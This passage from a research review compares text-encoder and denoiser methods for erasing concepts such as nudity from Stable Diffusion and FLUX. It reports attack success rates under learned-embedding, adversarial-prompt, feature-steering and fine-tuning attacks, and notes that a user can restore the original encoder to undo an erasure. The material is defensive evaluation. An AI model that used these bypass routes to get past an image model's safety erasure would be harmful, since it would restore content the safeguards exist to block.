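Erasing the concept in the denoiser instead helps more only if the original denoiser is not already public. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 is public, so a determined user can bypass either approach. With a new model, a developer can publish only the erased denoiser and keep the original private. A developer who instead publishes an intact denoiser with an erased copy of CLIP withholds only the original CLIP, which anyone can download elsewhere.

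Many cases lie between these two. A hosted service may let users upload pictures to edit, in which case the erased encoder controls only part of what the denoiser receives. It may also let users add words they have taught the model, and the encoder then has to process input that doesn't correspond to any text.

### Learned words

CCE, the attack that learns a new input vector for the erased concept, tests the encoder without ordinary words. Ahn and Jung ran it on nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.5:

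| Method | What it changes | Attack success rate under CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | nothing | 35.13% |
| UCE | denoiser | 25.66% |
| GLoCE | denoiser | 21.82% |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 18.52% |
| ESD | denoiser | 18.12% |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 6.15% |
| DES | text encoder | 5.76% |
| SalUn | denoiser | 4.27% |

DES and AdvUnlearn removed more than four fifths of the successful attacks, so they don't depend on recognising particular words. Safe-CLIP removed less than half. The results don't show that either network is the better one to retrain, since the best method in the table retrains the denoiser, and Safe-CLIP and ESD perform almost equally.

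These low rates are only moderately reassuring, because this version of CCE was much weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues used against AdvUnlearn. That test did not include DES, which came later.

CCE also tests less than the objection implies, because the learned vector replaces a word at the encoder's input and still passes through all 12 retrained blocks before reaching the denoiser. Someone who could give the denoiser an embedding directly would bypass those blocks, so we know without an experiment that no encoder method can reduce the success rate in that case.

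### Pictures as input

When a model edits a picture, the denoiser receives the picture as well as the embedding, so the chance of drawing nudity depends on both. TEA's bound accounts only for changes in the embedding, so it does not apply to editing as it stands.

Ahn and Jung tested this with Stable Diffusion's inpainting model and MMA attacks. Some attacks used only the prompt, and others used both the prompt and the picture. For each encoder, the table gives the share of results in which NudeNet detected nudity. The "Input pictures" column gives the share for the pictures before editing.

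| Attack | Input pictures | Original encoder | Safe-CLIP | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, prompt | 18.03% | 55.74% | 24.59% | 19.67% | 18.03% |
| Fixed, prompt and picture | 13.11% | 60.66% | 32.79% | 21.31% | 18.03% |
| White-box, prompt | 18.03% | 55.74% | 44.26% | 24.59% | 18.03% |
| White-box, prompt and picture | 13.11% | 60.66% | 45.90% | 22.95% | 26.23% |
| Average | 15.57% | 58.20% | 36.89% | 22.13% | 20.08% |

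On average, the results for DES were within five percentage points of those for the input pictures, and the results for AdvUnlearn were within seven. At least in these attacks, the text prompt evidently still strongly affects what an unchanged denoiser adds to a picture.

DES did worse than its average when the white-box attack used both prompt and picture. NudeNet flagged 26.23% of the results, twice the rate for the input pictures. If the test set has 61 pictures, as the rates suggest, it flagged 16 results compared with eight inputs. AdvUnlearn had 14 flagged results in the same test, so the two encoders are again too close to rank.

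The test also omits the most direct challenge to an erased encoder, which would be giving the denoiser a revealing picture with a harmless prompt or no prompt. All the attacks relied at least partly on a prompt for nudity, and the encoders had learned to stop such prompts.

Lee and colleagues ran a related test on ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. The original model began a picture of the object, and the model with that object erased finished it. An image classifier recognised the object in 9.4% of the finished pictures with HiRM-S, compared with 42.7% with UCE and 37.8% with ESD-x. In a second test, which added random noise during generation, the figures were 7.0% for HiRM-S, 21.9% for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x.

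The model with an intact denoiser did better than the two with altered ones, probably because the prompt guides every remaining step. If the erased encoder no longer represents "church", the denoiser can turn a vague outline of a steeple into something else.

STEREO, the denoiser method that searches for adversarial prompts before retraining, did better still, at 3.2% and 1.1%. But it also damaged other concepts more. The classifier recognised unrelated objects in only 52.8% of STEREO's pictures, compared with 81.1% for HiRM-S. (The figures for the denoiser methods come from an earlier study with the same procedure, and neither test covered nudity.)

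### Does retraining the denoiser remove the concept?

The objection depends on the assumption that the alternative, retraining the denoiser, removes a concept. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 concepts, using six methods that change the denoiser.

Researchers compared the original model's internal activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or with a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, to find features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They then added a fixed signal based on those features to the erased model's activations and generated new scenes, without changing the prompts or the weights.

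Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of the images, depending on the erasure method, compared with 91% for the original model. Signals built from randomly chosen features restored nudity in at most 6%. Bicycles returned in every image for four of the six methods. Van Gogh's style was much harder to restore, returning in at most 15% of images.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that denoiser erasure often leaves much of the ability in place. The added signal comes from the original model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it could supply some of the missing information instead of reactivating what was still there. Some images contained only textures or parts of the concept, and each published rate is the better of two runs with different settings.

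The two approaches therefore differ less than the objection suggests. An encoder method leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept, and a denoiser method often seems to as well. But restoring the concept takes much less skill with an encoder method, because someone can swap the original text encoder file back in without analyzing the model's activations.

### Fine-tuning after erasure

People who download a model often train it further, for example to draw their own dog. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), erased concepts can return after such training even when the new data is unrelated to them.

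In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from models and then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. With DreamBooth, the attack success rate for ESD rose from 2% to 24% on their basic test and from 20% to 51% under UnlearnDiffAtk, but fell from 47% to 24% on P4D. UCE's rate on the basic test rose only from 8% to 10%.

None of the methods in their main comparison retrains the text encoder, and their explanation concerns attention heads in the U-Net, whose outputs tend to move back towards those of the original model during fine-tuning. Encoder methods never edit those heads, so neither the numbers nor the explanation applies to AdvUnlearn, DES or TEA. Farashah and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks and leave resistance to them for future work.

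Whether later training brings the concept back probably depends on whether that training includes the encoder. If the encoder stays frozen, which Fuchi and Takagi describe as common, prompts for nudity keep their new embeddings, and the concept can return only if the denoiser learns to draw it from those. If the encoder is trained too, further updates might undo the erasure, which took TEA only about 16 updates. Fine-tuning a TEA or DES model on the same dog pictures, with and without the encoder, and repeating the attacks would test this.

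The closest existing evidence comes from putting AdvUnlearn's text encoder into the community models DreamShaper and Protogen, where attacks succeeded far more often than in v1.4. But other people had fine-tuned those models before the encoder was added, so the experiment did not test fine-tuning after erasure.

Deliberate retraining on pictures of the erased concept is harder to defend against. Li and colleagues say that existing methods that edit a model's weights, including their own, have no general guarantee against it. This adds little to the risk for an encoder method with published weights, because restoring the original encoder is easier than retraining.

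### Erasing in both networks

A provider can also erase the concept from both the text encoder and the denoiser. If someone then restores the original encoder, the changes to the denoiser remain.

Lee and colleagues tried this in FLUX.1-dev by adding HiRM-R's CLIP encoder to three models with nudity already erased from the denoiser. Each cell below gives the share of prompts that produced nudity before and after they added the encoder. The number in brackets is a simple prediction that assumes HiRM-R reduces nudity by the same proportion in these models as in the original. For example, on short Ring-A-Bell prompts, HiRM-R alone reduced the original model's rate from 88.42% to 37.89%, which is 43% of what it was. The same reduction would take ESD's rate from 41.05% to 17.6%.

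| Denoiser method | Ring-A-Bell, short | MMA | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.05% → 12.63% (17.6%) | 7.10% → 3.30% (2.7%) | 2.93% → 2.51% (2.1%) |
| EraseAnything | 29.47% → 3.16% (12.6%) | 6.60% → 2.50% (2.5%) | 2.64% → 1.57% (1.9%) |
| Ablating Concepts | 11.58% → 3.16% (5.0%) | 3.20% → 4.40% (1.2%) | 1.83% → 1.11% (1.3%) |

Eight of the nine rates fell, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions dropped by at most 0.001. Lee and colleagues describe the effect as synergy. That fits the Ring-A-Bell results, especially for EraseAnything, where the combination did much better than predicted. On MMA and I2P, the combinations did about as well as predicted or somewhat worse, so the effects of the two defences were mostly additive there.

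The exception is Ablating Concepts on MMA, where the rate rose from 3.20% to 4.40%, possibly because this method trained the denoiser to produce safe images from the original encoder's embeddings of nudity. The new encoder maps some prompts to embeddings that were not used in that training, and a few of these may still produce nudity. Erasing the concept from the denoiser with the new encoder already in place might avoid the problem.

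Lee and colleagues paired a text encoder from which HiRM-S had erased nudity with a denoiser from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities. Both erasures remained effective. Recognition of the erased celebrities hardly changed, from 3.46% to 3.64%, and the success rate on MMA prompts was 1.70%, compared with 3.30% for HiRM-S alone.

But recognition of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. An edit meant only to remove nudity therefore also removed about one in ten of the likenesses that SPEED had preserved, though Lee and colleagues call the overall loss marginal. The CLIP score on ordinary captions barely reflected this loss, at 0.304 for the combination and 0.306 for HiRM-S alone.

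The cause is unclear because the comparison doesn't include HiRM-S's encoder with the original denoiser on the same celebrities. If their likenesses also got worse in that setup, the encoder would be the cause. If not, the likely cause is a mismatch between the two edits. SPEED's changes to the denoiser were designed to preserve the other celebrities' original embeddings, which the new encoder no longer produces exactly.
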